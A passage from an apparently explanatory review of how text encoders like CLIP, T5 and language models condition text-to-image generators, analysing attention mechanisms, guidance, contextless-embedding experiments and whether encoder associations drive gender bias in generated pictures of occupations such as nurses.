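- **The vectors.** CLIP has a token embedding for "nurse", a contextual embedding at every layer and a single vector for the whole prompt.
- **The text.** "Nurse" has one contextual embedding in "a photo of a nurse" and another in "a photo of a male nurse".
- **The measure.** A cosine uses every dimension, while a projection on the direction from "man" to "woman" ignores most of them.
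- **The comparison.** A cosine of 0.3 means little without the cosines for random pairs, for "nurse" and "man", and for other occupations that are about as frequent.

Anyone claiming that the model agrees with people also has to specify which people. In *Concept Representations in Vector Space*, Durstewitz and Buehler (2026) collected short definitions of the same concepts from 125 participants and found that some individuals' definitions were consistently further from everyone else's. Historical period matters too. Tversky's students judged Austria and Hungary during the Cold War, and students today might well sort them differently.

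A testable version, with invented numbers, would compare CLIP's last-layer vectors for the nouns in "a photo of a nurse", "a photo of a woman" and "a photo of a man". It would claim that the cosine similarity between "nurse" and "woman" is 0.05 higher than between "nurse" and "man", and that the average gap for 50 occupations of similar frequency is 0.01.

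## How does text steer an image generator?

A bias in CLIP's vector for "nurse" can affect a picture only if it reaches the image model. OpenAI trained CLIP on pictures as well as text, so the bias can come from either.

### How CLIP learns from captions

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) collected 400 million pictures with accompanying text from the internet for *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. To cover many subjects, they searched for text containing any of 500,000 queries, including every word that occurs at least 100 times in English Wikipedia. They kept at most 20,000 picture-text pairs per query.

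CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder, which turn a picture and a caption into vectors with the same number of dimensions. The caption's vector comes from the end marker in the text encoder's last layer. During training, the program takes a batch of 32,768 pairs and computes the cosine of every picture with every caption, about a billion cosines in all. For picture i, the loss is

ℓᵢ = −log [ exp(s · cos(Iᵢ, Tᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(s · cos(Iᵢ, Tⱼ)) ]

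Here Iᵢ is the picture's vector, Tᵢ is the vector of its own caption, the sum runs over all the captions in the batch, and s is a learned scale. The fraction is the probability that CLIP assigns to the right caption. The program also computes the loss for each caption over all the pictures, then averages the two losses. This is called a contrastive loss because it depends on how much better a pair matches than the alternatives do.

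Suppose a picture of a nurse has a cosine of 0.30 with its own caption, and 0.25 and 0.20 with two others. At the initial scale of about 14, the right caption gets a probability of 0.58. At 100, the highest scale that Radford and colleagues allowed, it gets 0.99. A cosine of 0.30 can therefore be an excellent match in CLIP if the wrong captions score slightly lower.

Each training update moves a caption's vector towards the vector of its own picture and away from those of the other pictures. This is much like word2vec, with pictures in place of context words. Captions that mention nurses move towards the features that distinguish pictures of nurses from other pictures, such as scrubs and hospital corridors. If most of the nurses in the pictures are women, those features include looking like a woman, even if no caption mentions gender.

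Like most language models, T5 can associate nurses with women only through words, because it learned by filling in missing stretches of text. But some newer encoders, such as Qwen2.5-VL, are language models that also process images. Alibaba's *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) lists the existing alignment of Qwen2.5-VL's language and visual spaces as one reason for choosing it.

CLIP's loss applies directly only to the end marker's last-layer vector. The last-layer vector for a word such as "nurse" doesn't affect the loss, but the word's vector one layer earlier does, because the last layer can use it to compute the end marker's vector. This may be one reason some generators use CLIP's second-to-last layer.

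### Training the image model

The image model learns what to do with the text vectors from captioned pictures. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021), the paper behind Stable Diffusion, gives the training objective as

L = E ‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, τ(y))‖²

Here, y is the caption and τ(y) is its list of text vectors. The symbol z_t is the noisy latent at noise level t, ε is the noise the program added, and ε_θ is the image model's estimate of that noise. E means the average over pictures, captions, noise levels and random noise.

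The text vectors reduce this loss only if they help predict the noise. They hardly matter at low noise levels, where the latent still shows most of the picture, but at high noise levels the caption is the main clue. Since the loss squares the errors, the best estimate is an average over all the training pictures that could have produced the latent and have that caption, weighted by how likely each one is. This average reflects both the details in a caption and those that tend to accompany it. If 90% of the training pictures captioned "a nurse" show women, an accurate image model has to reflect that, even if the text vector is neutral.

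In the original latent diffusion system, the developers trained the text encoder together with the image model, using this same loss.

Stable Diffusion 3, Qwen-Image and many other recent systems use a variant called flow matching. The program mixes the picture and the noise in proportions 1 − t and t, and the network learns the direction from one to the other. The network takes the text vectors as input in the same way.

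### Cross-attention

Inside the image model, the latent becomes a grid of patches, each with its own vector. In cross-attention, the patches supply the queries, and the text tokens supply the keys and values:

Q = W_Q φ(z_t), K = W_K τ(y), V = W_V τ(y)

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Here φ(z_t) is the list of patch vectors. Otherwise this is the same calculation as self-attention, done for all the patches at once.

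Take the prompt "a red cube" and a patch in the middle of the forming cube. To keep the example small, leave out "a" and the end marker, and let the start marker act as a filler token with no content. With invented two-dimensional vectors and a query of (2, 1), the numbers are:

| | Start marker | "red" | "cube" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key | (0, 0) | (2, 0) | (0, 2) |
| Dot product with the query | 0 | 4 | 2 |
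| Score (divided by √2) | 0 | 2.83 | 1.41 |
| Weight | 0.045 | 0.768 | 0.187 |
| Value | (0, 0) | (2, 0) | (0, 2) |

The layer adds the weighted sum of the values, (1.54, 0.37), to the patch's vector. If the first dimension stands for redness and the second for the shape of a cube, the patch becomes much redder and slightly more cube-like. A background patch with the query (−2, −2) would put 0.894 of its weight on the start marker and receive only (0.11, 0.11), so the text would barely change it.

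The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) points out that the output of cross-attention is always a weighted combination of the transformed text vectors. This is additive composition again, but with different weights for each patch.

In the prompt "a red cube and a blue ball", nothing in the formula records that "red" describes the cube, so a patch of the ball can use "red" as well. To prevent this, either the text encoder has to include the pairing in the vectors, or the image model has to infer it.

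Researchers often plot the weights to see where in the picture each word acts. *CoCoNO* (2024), a method for choosing better starting noise, averages them over layers and heads on a 16 × 16 grid. In one of its examples, the weights for "cow" and "buffalo" highlight the right animals. The method first removes the start marker and rescales the remaining weights, so its maps don't show how much weight the filler received. A map of weights also can't show what a word contributed. A patch with a high weight on "nurse" may receive information about a uniform, a gender or both, depending on the value vector.

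### Joint attention

Stable Diffusion 3 has no separate cross-attention. Its developers describe the replacement, joint attention, in *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024). The image model is itself a transformer (a diffusion transformer), and it puts the text tokens and image patches in one sequence:

Q = [Q_text; Q_image], K = [K_text; K_image], V = [V_text; V_image]

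The semicolon means one list follows the other, and the attention formula stays the same. Every token can now use information from every other token, so patches can use information from words, and words from both patches and other words. According to *TIDE* (2026), most leading image models now work this way.

With cross-attention, the image model receives the same text vectors at every layer and denoising step, whereas with joint attention, each block of the image model changes the encoder's vectors, as *Rare Text Semantics Were Always There in Your Diffusion Transformer* (2025) emphasizes. This matters for tracing bias, because if the vector for "nurse" leans towards "woman" halfway through a joint-attention model, the lean may have come from the partly formed picture rather than the text encoder.

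Image patches also take some of the weight that would otherwise go to the text. In the red cube example, the exponentials of the three scores add up to 22. If the other patches added 66, the weight on "red" would fall from 0.77 to 0.19. In a model with cross-attention, patches usually exchange information in separate layers, so they don't reduce the weight on the text. For a picture 1,024 pixels square, Stable Diffusion 3 has 4,096 image patches and only 154 text positions, but a few positions can still receive a large share of the weight.

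The developers compared joint attention with cross-attention on 12 million captioned pictures, and joint attention did clearly better on validation loss, picture quality and how well pictures matched their captions. In their version, text and image tokens have separate weight matrices and are combined only in the attention step. *SeFi-Image* (2026) starts with separate matrices and switches to shared ones in later layers, while the generator in the *MOSS-Image Technical Report* (2026) processes both kinds of token in a single stream with shared weights throughout.

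### One vector for the whole picture

Some generators also use a pooled vector for the whole prompt. In Stable Diffusion 3 it consists of the summary vectors from two versions of CLIP, with 768 and 1,280 entries, placed end to end. A small network combines it with the noise level to produce two lists of numbers, α and β, which rescale and shift the vectors inside the image model:

h′ = α ⊙ h + β

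Here h is the vector for one patch, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. Within a given layer, α and β are the same for every patch. The pooled vector can therefore make the whole picture darker or more like a photograph, but it can't by itself put a red cube on the left and a blue one on the right. If CLIP's pooled vector for "a photo of a nurse" is skewed towards women, that skew affects the picture through α and β as well as through attention to the word "nurse".

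The Stable Diffusion 3 developers say the model needs token vectors as well as the pooled vector because the pooled vector retains only coarse information. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Study of Decoder-Only LLMs for Text-to-Image Generation*, added a pooled vector to two generators that already used token vectors from a language model. They scored how well pictures matched their prompts on a scale from 0 to 1. One generator's score stayed at 0.737, and the other's fell from 0.710 to 0.698. This suggests that a pooled vector adds little when the token vectors are good, though neither generator used CLIP as its text encoder.

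### Classifier-free guidance

Even with all these connections, pictures often match their prompts only loosely. The usual remedy is classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced. At each denoising step, the program runs the image model twice, once with the prompt and once with an empty one, and exaggerates the difference:

ε̃ = ε_θ(z_t, t, ∅) + s · [ ε_θ(z_t, t, τ(y)) − ε_θ(z_t, t, ∅) ]

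The symbol ∅ stands for the empty prompt, and s is now the guidance scale. At s = 1, the empty-prompt estimate cancels out. Suppose the noise estimate for one number in the latent is 0.20 without the prompt and 0.30 with it. At s = 7, the program uses 0.20 + 7 × 0.10 = 0.90, far beyond either estimate. Ho and Salimans write the scale as 1 + w, so s = 7 corresponds to w = 6.

This works only if the image model has been trained on empty prompts, so developers hide some of the captions during training. The *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) gives a rate of 10%. Some programs represent the missing caption by encoding an empty string, as *Implementing and Experimenting with Diffusion Models for Text-to-Image Generation* (2022) describes. Stable Diffusion 3's developers instead set the output of each of its three text encoders to zero, independently, 46.4% of the time, so all three are zero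 in about 10% of training steps (0.464³).

With an empty prompt, the model predicts what an uncaptioned picture from its training set would look like. This reference isn't neutral, so guidance exaggerates whatever sets "a photo of a nurse" apart from the average training picture.

Ho and Salimans explain the effect with probabilities. By Bayes' rule, the ratio of p(x | y) to p(x) is proportional to p(y | x), the probability that a picture x would have the caption y. With perfect noise estimates, guidance therefore steers towards pictures that are both likely given the caption and easy to recognize from it, roughly in proportion to

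p(x | y) · p(y | x)ˢ⁻¹

They warn that with real networks the difference between the two estimates generally doesn't correspond to any actual classifier. The intuition still fits their finding that stronger guidance improves individual pictures but reduces the variety among them. That loss of variety could also change the share of each demographic group.

In the original latent diffusion system, a guidance scale of 1.5 improved the FID score, which measures the statistical distance between generated and real pictures, from 23.31 to 12.63. Wang and colleagues found that the guidance scale may affect how well pictures match prompts more than the choice of text encoder does. Comparing generators with different guidance scales is therefore a poor way to judge their text encoders.

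### Which text encoder does each generator use?

Early generators used CLIP, and later ones added T5 or replaced both with a language model. Podell, English and colleagues (2023), in *SDXL*, added a second text encoder to Stable Diffusion, and Stable Diffusion 3 has three. For the FLUX models, Spingarn, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Text-to-Image Models Need Less from Text Encoders Than You Think*, list the encoders. The table combines their list with information from Wang and colleagues and from the developers of the other systems:

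| Generator | Text encoder | Layer that supplies the token vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | CLIP | Last |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | Two versions of CLIP, and T5 | Second-to-last for CLIP, last for T5 |
| FLUX.1 | T5, plus a pooled vector from CLIP | Last |
| SANA | Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters) | Last |
| Qwen-Image | Qwen2.5-VL | Last |
| FLUX.2 | Mistral, or Qwen3 in the small Klein version | Several, joined together |
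| SeFi-Image | Qwen3-VL | Several, joined together |

Other generators from 2026 also use language models to encode prompts. Qwen-Image-2.0 uses a frozen Qwen3-VL, but the architecture section of its report doesn't specify which layer. MOSS-Image uses a frozen Qwen3.5 with 9 billion parameters. *Lens* (2026) uses GPT-OSS, with 20 billion parameters, and found that a strong encoder let the generator follow prompts in other languages after training on English captions alone. This makes sense if the encoder gives a sentence and its translation similar vectors, which the image model can treat alike.

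The choice of layer matters because a language model's late layers probably shift towards predicting the next token. Wang and colleagues tested this by training 27 generators with the same design and the same 46 million captioned pictures, changing only how they encoded the text. They then had GPT-4o judge how well the pictures matched 1,600 prompts:

| Text vectors | Score |
|---|---|
| CLIP, last layer | 0.622 |
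| T5, last layer | 0.741 |
| Mistral 7B, first layer | 0.375 |
| Mistral 7B, layer 15 | 0.725 |
| Mistral 7B, second-to-last layer | 0.710 |
| Mistral 7B, last layer | 0.675 |
| Mistral 7B, average of all layers after rescaling | 0.769 |

Mistral did worse than T5 with its last layer but better with the average of all its layers. T5 gained almost nothing from averaging (0.747), which fits the explanation, since its encoder doesn't have to predict the next token. CLIP's low score is harder to interpret because its encoder was less than a tenth the size of T5 and could take in only 77 tokens, while the researchers had used a language model to lengthen the prompts.

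Developers haven't settled on which layer of the text encoder to use. *i1* (2026) uses the last layer of every Qwen3 and T5Gemma encoder it compares, while the video generator HunyuanVideo-1.5 uses the third-from-last layer of its encoder. Qwen-Image shows that a generator can work well with the last layer. *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) reports that feeding Qwen-Image vectors from earlier layers fails, but this doesn't show that the last layer is the best choice, because Qwen-Image's image model learned from last-layer vectors and its training didn't require it to interpret any others.

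Several of these systems can change the user's prompt before encoding it. Qwen-Image places a fixed instruction before the prompt, and Qwen-Image-2.0 and MOSS-Image can have a language model rewrite it.

### Closed systems and single networks

Much less is known about the most popular commercial generators. The *MOSS-Image Technical Report* compares its system with GPT Image 2, Nano Banana Pro, Seedream 5.0 Pro and Qwen Image 3.0 Pro, but it can compare only the pictures they produce. OpenAI and Google don't appear to have published which text encoders GPT Image 2 and Nano Banana Pro use, or whether they have separate encoders. The *Qwen-Image Technical Report* says the Seedream series uses joint attention, but it dates from 2025, so this may not be true of Seedream 5.0 Pro.

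Some published designs have no separate text encoder. In *Transfusion* (2024), a single transformer learns both to predict the next token of text and to remove noise from images. It still computes a contextual embedding for "nurse", which anyone with access to the model could measure. But the same weights process words and pictures, and both kinds of training shape them. Wang and colleagues swapped the text encoder and kept the image model, which isn't possible with this design, so it may not make sense to ask whether the text encoder or the image model caused a bias.

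Outsiders can't measure the embeddings in a closed system either. They can only change the prompt and count the people in the pictures, so they can't tell which stage caused a skew.

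## How much of the text embedding does the image model use?

Researchers can test how an open generator uses the text vectors by changing only those vectors and comparing the resulting images. They need such experiments because a text encoder can capture information that the image model doesn't use. T5's vector for "nurse" may reflect every other word in the prompt, but that context affects the image only if the image model has learned to use it.

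### Averaging the context away

Spingarn and colleagues removed the context from the vectors and checked whether the pictures got worse. They collected sentences containing a given token, mostly photo captions, ran each one through the text encoder and averaged the token's vectors. The result is a contextless embedding. In "a red cube", the vector for "red" now comes from sentences about, say, red buses and red dresses, and contains nothing about this cube. They made three versions:

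1. The token version averages over sentences that contain the token anywhere.
2. The word version keeps the pieces of a word together. T5 splits "cube" into "cu" and "be", so the averages for these tokens come only from sentences with the word "cube". This matters often, since T5 splits about 32% of the words in MS-COCO, a large set of photo captions.
3. The position-tagged version also requires the word to be in the same position as in the prompt.

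The third version works because text encoders leave a trace of each token's position in its vector. In a test on 230,000 tokens, Spingarn and colleagues could usually recover a token's exact position from its vector. Without that trace, prompts that differ only in word order would give the image model the same set of vectors.

They put the averages into Stable Diffusion 3, FLUX.1 Schnell and FLUX.2 Klein without retraining anything. Gemma 3, a language model that can process images, then judged whether the contextless or the normal picture matched the prompt clearly better, or neither. The table shows how often each contextless version was no worse than the full embedding. The last column shows how often the full embedding was no worse than the position-tagged version:

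| Generator | Prompts | Tokens | Words | Position-tagged | Full embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3 | DrawBench | 42% | 59% | 63% | 72% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | GenEval | 44% | 69% | 69% | 74% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | MS-COCO | 46% | 50% | 71% | 78% |
| FLUX.1 | DrawBench | 39% | 41% | 56% | 79% |
| FLUX.1 | GenEval | 53% | 59% | 74% | 82% |
| FLUX.1 | MS-COCO | 55% | 57% | 65% | 82% |
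| FLUX.2 | DrawBench | 31% | 41% | 54% | 85% |
| FLUX.2 | GenEval | 33% | 44% | 67% | 97% |
| FLUX.2 | MS-COCO | 43% | 57% | 67% | 91% |

The position-tagged version reached about 65% in six of the nine tests and fell short of that on DrawBench, a set of deliberately difficult prompts. These rates include ties, so they mean little without the last column. Spingarn and colleagues describe the two kinds of embedding as on par. That is fair for Stable Diffusion 3 on GenEval, where the judge preferred the full embedding for 31% of prompts and the contextless one for 27%. It is less so for FLUX.2, where the judge preferred the full embedding for 33% of the same prompts and the contextless one for 3%.

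In a study with 25 participants and 30 prompts from each of two sets, people had no clear preference on 63% of the DrawBench prompts and 60% of the GenEval prompts, compared with 43% and 47% when Gemma judged the same prompts. People preferred the picture made with the full embedding on 20% of the DrawBench prompts and the other picture on 16%. On GenEval, the figures were 25% and 14%. Thirty prompts shared among three generators are too few to conclude much about any one of them.

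### Where the loss of context hurts

The contextless pictures were no worse in 88% to 100% of cases for prompts that name a single object, but in only 24% to 37% for prompts that ask for written text in the picture. Spingarn and colleagues attribute the lower figure to quotation marks, which change the vector of the word inside them. Presumably this change helps the image model write "cat" instead of drawing one, and averaging the vector over ordinary sentences removes it.

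Long prompts were also difficult. On DPG-Bench, a set of detailed descriptions, the position-tagged version was no worse in 47% of cases for Stable Diffusion 3, 57% for FLUX.1 and 42% for FLUX.2. Without position tags, no generator scored above 19%. Spingarn and colleagues say these prompts average 408 words, but *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 82 tokens for the same 1,065 prompts. The 408 is probably a count of characters.

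GenEval's own scoring method checks whether the requested objects, colours and positions are in the picture. FLUX.1 scored about the same without context (70.7) as with full embeddings (70.4), and Stable Diffusion 3 lost about two points. FLUX.2 fell from 82.3 to 71.3. Its score for prompts with two objects dropped from 92.7 to 58.9, and its score for giving each object the right colour from 66.8 to 49.5.

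Of the three models, FLUX.2 does best with full embeddings, and it is the only one whose text encoder is a general language model. It may have learned to use more of the context that such an encoder supplies. However, an average over many sentences is unlike any vector the image model received in training, and that mismatch could cause some of the damage. A worse picture therefore doesn't prove that the missing context was useful.

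### When one word alters another

In *Follow the Flow*, Kaplan, Toker and colleagues (2025) examined what individual vectors contain. They encoded a whole prompt with T5, kept the vectors for one token or one word, and replaced all the others with vectors from a prompt made only of filler tokens. They then used FLUX.1 Schnell to generate an image from the modified set of vectors and a vision-language model to identify what was in the image.

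One token is often enough for the image model to draw the right object. T5 splits "pelican" into "pe", "lic" and "an", and only "lic" produces a pelican by itself. For "San Francisco's Golden Gate Bridge", the token "gate" is enough. At least one token was enough by itself for 89% of the words and fixed expressions tested. Dropping the tokens that didn't produce the right object raised the share of pictures that matched their prompts from 84.1% to 87.6%.

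But "lic" means nothing alone. It produces a pelican because T5 has already combined the word's three pieces, so context within a word clearly affects the picture. This also helps explain why Spingarn and colleagues' word version generally did better than their token version.

A word's vector can also pick up context from other words in the prompt. In "a pool next to a table", the vector for "pool" produces a pool table. In "a businesswoman on a runway", "businesswoman" alters the vector for "runway", presumably towards the fashion kind. Kaplan and colleagues counted a word as influenced when its picture showed another item from the prompt but the picture of the same word encoded alone did not. This happened in 11% of cases. Some of these influences were harmless, such as "black" affecting "bear" in "a black bear". The rest were semantic leakage, in which one word changes how an unrelated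 word is represented or drawn. The researchers put leakage at 31% of the influenced cases in the main text but at 6.5% in an appendix, so its frequency is unclear.

Context may also have influenced the remaining 89% of cases. The test detects an influence only if another item becomes visible in the picture, so it would usually miss a change in a person's apparent age or gender.

Kaplan and colleagues tested whether leakage in the vectors causes errors in complete pictures, using 110 prompts likely to provoke it, such as "a bat is flying over a baseball stadium", which tends to produce a baseball bat. Leakage occurred in 104 of them. They then encoded the affected word or phrase by itself and replaced its vectors in the encoded prompt with the new ones, which removed 85% of the errors. "Baseball stadium" was still in the prompt, so the swap shouldn't have helped if the confusion between the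 two kinds of bat came from the image model alone. This is good evidence that FLUX.1 uses the context in T5's vectors, but because the prompts were chosen to cause trouble, the test can't show how often that context matters.

The repair removes context from one word, roughly as Spingarn and colleagues did for every word. Removing context also removes the leakage, which may be why their judge sometimes preferred the picture made without context.

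Kaplan and colleagues also found information in the text embedding that the image model doesn't use. In about 7% of cases, an item was missing from the full picture and from every picture made from its own tokens. A language model could still describe two thirds of these items correctly from the vectors. It described "tuba" as an instrument played by blowing into a mouthpiece, while FLUX drew a lamp. The word "without" had no effect on the picture in any of 100 cases, even though the vector encoded its meaning.

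### Older image models

Stable Diffusion 2.1 and SDXL use a different kind of image model, called a U-Net. It relies mainly on filters that combine neighbouring parts of the picture, and receives the text through cross-attention. With position-tagged contextless embeddings, Stable Diffusion 2.1 produced pictures that were no worse than normal in only 0.2% of cases, and SDXL in only 4%. Spingarn and colleagues conclude that newer image models, which are transformers, interpret much of the language themselves, while U-Nets depend on the text encoder to do it.

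But the text encoders also differ. Both U-Nets use versions of CLIP, in which the end marker summarizes the whole caption. Kaplan and colleagues tested SDXL-Turbo, a faster version of SDXL, and found that the end marker alone produced a matching picture for 62% of prompts, compared with 73% for the full embedding. Averaging the end marker over unrelated captions destroys that summary. In SDXL-Turbo, 55% of words and expressions also had no single token that could produce them, compared with 11% in FLUX.1.

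Spingarn and colleagues therefore ran a second comparison in which both architectures used the same text encoder, a frozen T5. They trained a small U-Net and a small transformer on 10,000 tiny pictures of coloured shapes, with captions such as "a red circle left of a blue square". The contextless embedding did no worse than the full one in 67.56% of cases for the transformer and 26.27% for the U-Net, so the architecture does seem to matter. But the U-Net's 26% is far above the earlier 0.2%, so CLIP may well explain part of the earlier collapse.

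The transformer's result is also less impressive than it looks, because the captions contained only two relations, "left of" and "right of". A model with no information about the relation could still place the shapes correctly half the time.

An earlier experiment also suggests that U-Nets need the encoder to combine the words. In *Diffusion Lens*, Toker, Orgad and colleagues (2024) gave the image model the prompt's vectors from intermediate layers of the text encoder instead of the final ones. They tested Stable Diffusion 2.1 and DeepFloyd, which combines U-Nets with T5. In DeepFloyd, single objects mostly became recognizable between layers 4 and 16 of 24, an object in an unusual colour between layers 16 and 20, and two objects with different colours between layers 20 and 24.

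For the prompt "a cake on a cloud", layer 8 produced a cake decorated with a cloud, and layer 20 produced a cake with clouds for frosting. Only the last layer produced a cake on a cloud. Toker and colleagues describe the early layers as a "bag of concepts", whose images contain the right things but show no clear relations between them. The image models were trained only on final-layer vectors, so their images may misrepresent what some of the earlier vectors encode.

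More processing by the encoder doesn't always help. About 80% of the simple prompts that failed with the final layer produced a correct picture with an earlier layer.

### Filler tokens as scratch space

Generators usually extend short prompts to a fixed length with filler called padding tokens. The encoder processes these too, so their vectors could contain information about the prompt. *Padding Tone* (2025) tested this in six generators by replacing either the words' vectors or the padding vectors with ones from a prompt made only of padding.

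In the four generators with frozen text encoders, including Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, the encoder put almost nothing useful in the padding. In the other two, the developers had trained or adapted the encoder for making images, and the padding alone could produce recognizable pictures. An encoder apparently learns to use the padding only if its training rewards doing so. *Uncovering the Text Embedding in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) reports a slightly larger role for padding in Stable Diffusion with a CLIP encoder, where the padding seemed to affect a picture's style more than its content.

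FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3 fill the padding with information later, inside the image model. Both use joint attention, which lets text vectors take in information from the forming picture. *Padding Tone* replaced every word's vector in FLUX before each attention block, so that only the padding could pass on information about the prompt. The picture for "a cozy living room with a raccoon napping on the couch" was still cosy, but didn't match the prompt well. Pictures made this way averaged 0.72 on a similarity scale where the normal picture scores 1, compared with 0.46 for a prompt of pure padding.

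Qwen-Image does something similar with its template tokens, five fixed tokens that follow the user's text. Li and colleagues averaged the vectors for these tokens over 100 prompts, then substituted the average for the tokens' own vectors in 40 other prompts. The pictures hardly changed (the median similarity was 0.99), so the encoder stores little about the prompt there. Yet for GenEval prompts, 76% of the attention from image patches to text went to the template tokens. In the first block of the image model, the patches get the prompt's content from its words. In the second block, the template tokens copy the object's identity from the patches, and later blocks get it from the template tokens.

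### How large does the encoder need to be?

FLUX.1's T5 encoder comes from a model with 11 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Down Text Encoders of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, trained smaller versions of T5 to replace it. They first tried to make the small encoder reproduce the large one's vectors, but it ended up giving "rat", "cat" and "man" the same vector. It worked much better to adjust the small encoder until FLUX made the same predictions with either set of vectors. The first three score columns below come from a benchmark for complex prompts, and the last shows how often FLUX wrote the requested text correctly in full:

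| Size of T5 | Colour | Shape | Position in the picture | Written text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 billion | 79.1 | 57.2 | 27.2 | 51.2% |
| 3 billion | 77.8 | 54.9 | 24.9 | 48.8% |
| 220 million | 73.4 | 43.5 | 25.5 | 35.6% |
| 60 million | 72.6 | 39.6 | 25.3 | 9.3% |

The 220-million-parameter version is 50 times smaller than the original T5 encoder. In a small user study, people judged that pictures made with the two encoders matched the prompt equally well in 82.7% of comparisons, though the smaller one was much less accurate on shapes and written text. Its vectors were distributed quite differently from the original's, so FLUX evidently doesn't need T5's exact geometry.

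This shows that much of the encoder's size is unnecessary for drawing pictures. It doesn't show that context is unnecessary, because the small T5 still lets every word's vector depend on the rest of the prompt. Developers still choose large encoders. *SeFi-Image* justifies using a language model partly by the model's handling of long prompts and written text, the same two areas where contextless embeddings did badly.

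### Two ways to place a square

Pictures are often just as good without context, yet changing the context in one word's vector fixes many errors. Wang, Fan and Pan (2026) offer a likely explanation in *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers*. They trained transformers from scratch to draw two shapes from prompts such as "red square above and to the left of blue circle". Some of the transformers received T5's vectors, while others received a fixed random vector for each token plus a signal for its position, which contains even less information than Spingarn and colleagues' position-tagged averages.

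The image models learned the task with both random vectors and T5 embeddings. The largest models drew the relation correctly in 84% of pictures with random vectors and 81% with T5. With random vectors but no position signal, the relation was correct in only 21%.

The two models solve the problem differently. With random vectors, one attention head uses the relation words to mark where the first object should go, and a later head puts the right shape there. With T5, the image model gets the relation mainly from the vector for the second shape. Masking the relation words had little effect, but masking the second shape word lowered accuracy on the relation by 50%. Wang, Fan and Pan could move an object by changing that vector alone, subtracting a direction for "lower left" and adding one for "lower right".

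The model with T5 embeddings is more fragile than the one with random vectors. Adding "the" before the second object cut the T5 model's accuracy on relations from 81% to 50%, while the random-vector model stayed at about 85%. The extra word slightly changes the T5 vector for the second shape, which the image model treats as a change in position.

A transformer can work out relations from word meanings and positions, but it may not do so if the encoder's output already contains those relations. Large generators may be able to use either method. Wang, Fan and Pan found spatial information in both the relation words and the object words in PixArt-Sigma, a generator trained on ordinary pictures. This is only weak evidence, because the model was very poor at spatial relations.

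Contextless embeddings are sufficient for many prompts, especially simple ones, but the image model may still use context when it is there. If a generator has two sources for the same information, removing one will often do little damage, even if the generator normally uses both. The leakage experiments show that FLUX.1 does use context.

### What averaging leaves in place

Even if image models need little from the text encoder, the encoder could still be responsible for a lot of bias. This is an inference, since none of these studies measured demographic skew.

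Averaging removes what is particular to one sentence and keeps what a word's uses have in common. Let g be a direction from "man" to "woman", and let n₁ to n_k be the vectors for "nurse" in k sentences. Then

g · [ (n₁ + … + n_k) / k ] = (g · n₁ + … + g · n_k) / k

The lean of the average vector is the average of the leans. If "nurse" leans towards "woman" by 0.20, 0.10 and 0 in three sentences, the contextless vector leans by 0.10. The average is also shorter than the original vectors, because the parts that differ between sentences partly cancel out. If the original vectors and g have length 1 and the average has length 0.8, the cosine of the average with g is 0.10 / 0.8 = 0.125. Relative to its length, the contextless vector therefore leans slightly more than a typical contextual one.

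In "a male nurse", averaging would remove the effect of "male" on the vector for "nurse" and restore the usual gender association. "A photo of a nurse" has hardly any context to remove, so the contextless vector should be much like the original, including any gender association. Re-encoding "nurse" by itself, as in Kaplan and colleagues' repair, would not remove that association either. It would only prevent other words in the prompt from adding to it.

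The judging method couldn't have revealed a difference in gender anyway, because Gemma compared how well each picture matched its prompt, and a man and a woman in scrubs match "a nurse" equally well. A generator could have drawn twice as many male nurses with contextless embeddings, or none, and received the same score.

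## Do associations in the text encoder produce biased images?

When a text encoder places "a nurse" nearer to "a female nurse" than to "a male nurse", the image model receives a vector close to the one for "a female nurse". If the model draws similar pictures for similar vectors, most of the nurses it draws will be women, because of an association introduced by the encoder before the first denoising step.

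An image generator might draw nurses as women because its text encoder associates nurses with women, or because the image model learned to do so from its own training pictures. Both networks learned from the web, so the occupations that the encoder associates with women will tend to be the ones drawn as women, whether or not the encoder's associations have any effect. A correlation between the two is therefore weak evidence that the encoder causes the bias. To separate the explanations, researchers have to change one component and leave the other alone.

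### Distances and skew

*LightFair* (2025) introduces a method for making Stable Diffusion fairer by retraining its text encoder. Its researchers began by measuring how unevenly CLIP places each occupation between men and women:

D = | s(t, m) − s(t, f) |

Here t is CLIP's vector for a prompt such as "Photo portrait of a nurse", m and f are the average CLIP vectors of generated pictures of male and female nurses, and s is the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine). If t has a cosine of 0.22 with m and 0.26 with f, then D is 0.04. The researchers computed D for 80 occupations and generated 500 pictures of each. Occupations with a larger D had a stronger gender skew, but the researchers show this trend only in a chart, without a correlation coefficient. Because D is an absolute value, it doesn't show which gender is closer to the prompt. In separate plots for "CEO" and "nurse", the closer gender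 was the one Stable Diffusion usually draws.

In *Bias Begets Bias*, Kuchlous, Li and Wang (2024) measured whether the embedding of each of 146 professions was closer to its male or female version. For "nurse", for example, they divided the cosine similarity between "nurse" and "nurse, man" by that between "nurse" and "nurse, woman". In Stable Diffusion 2.1, this ratio correlated only mildly with the share of men in the generated pictures.

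*LightFair* concludes that the image model amplifies the encoder's bias, but its comparison doesn't establish this. For six occupations, the paper compared a gap between text vectors with a gap between image vectors and found that the image gap was larger. CLIP's text vectors and image vectors can be spread out very differently, so the sizes of the two gaps aren't comparable. If CLIP separates pictures of men and women more sharply than it separates the corresponding words, the image gap will be larger even when the image model adds no bias.

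### Would equal distances give equal odds?

*LightFair* also contains a theorem. It concludes that Stable Diffusion draws men and women equally often for "nurse" exactly when the prompt's vector is equally far from the encodings of "male nurse" and "female nurse". The proof needs three assumptions:

1. The probability of each gender depends on distance through a fixed formula.
2. The image model always draws the content that the prompt names.
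3. Gender and occupation are statistically independent.

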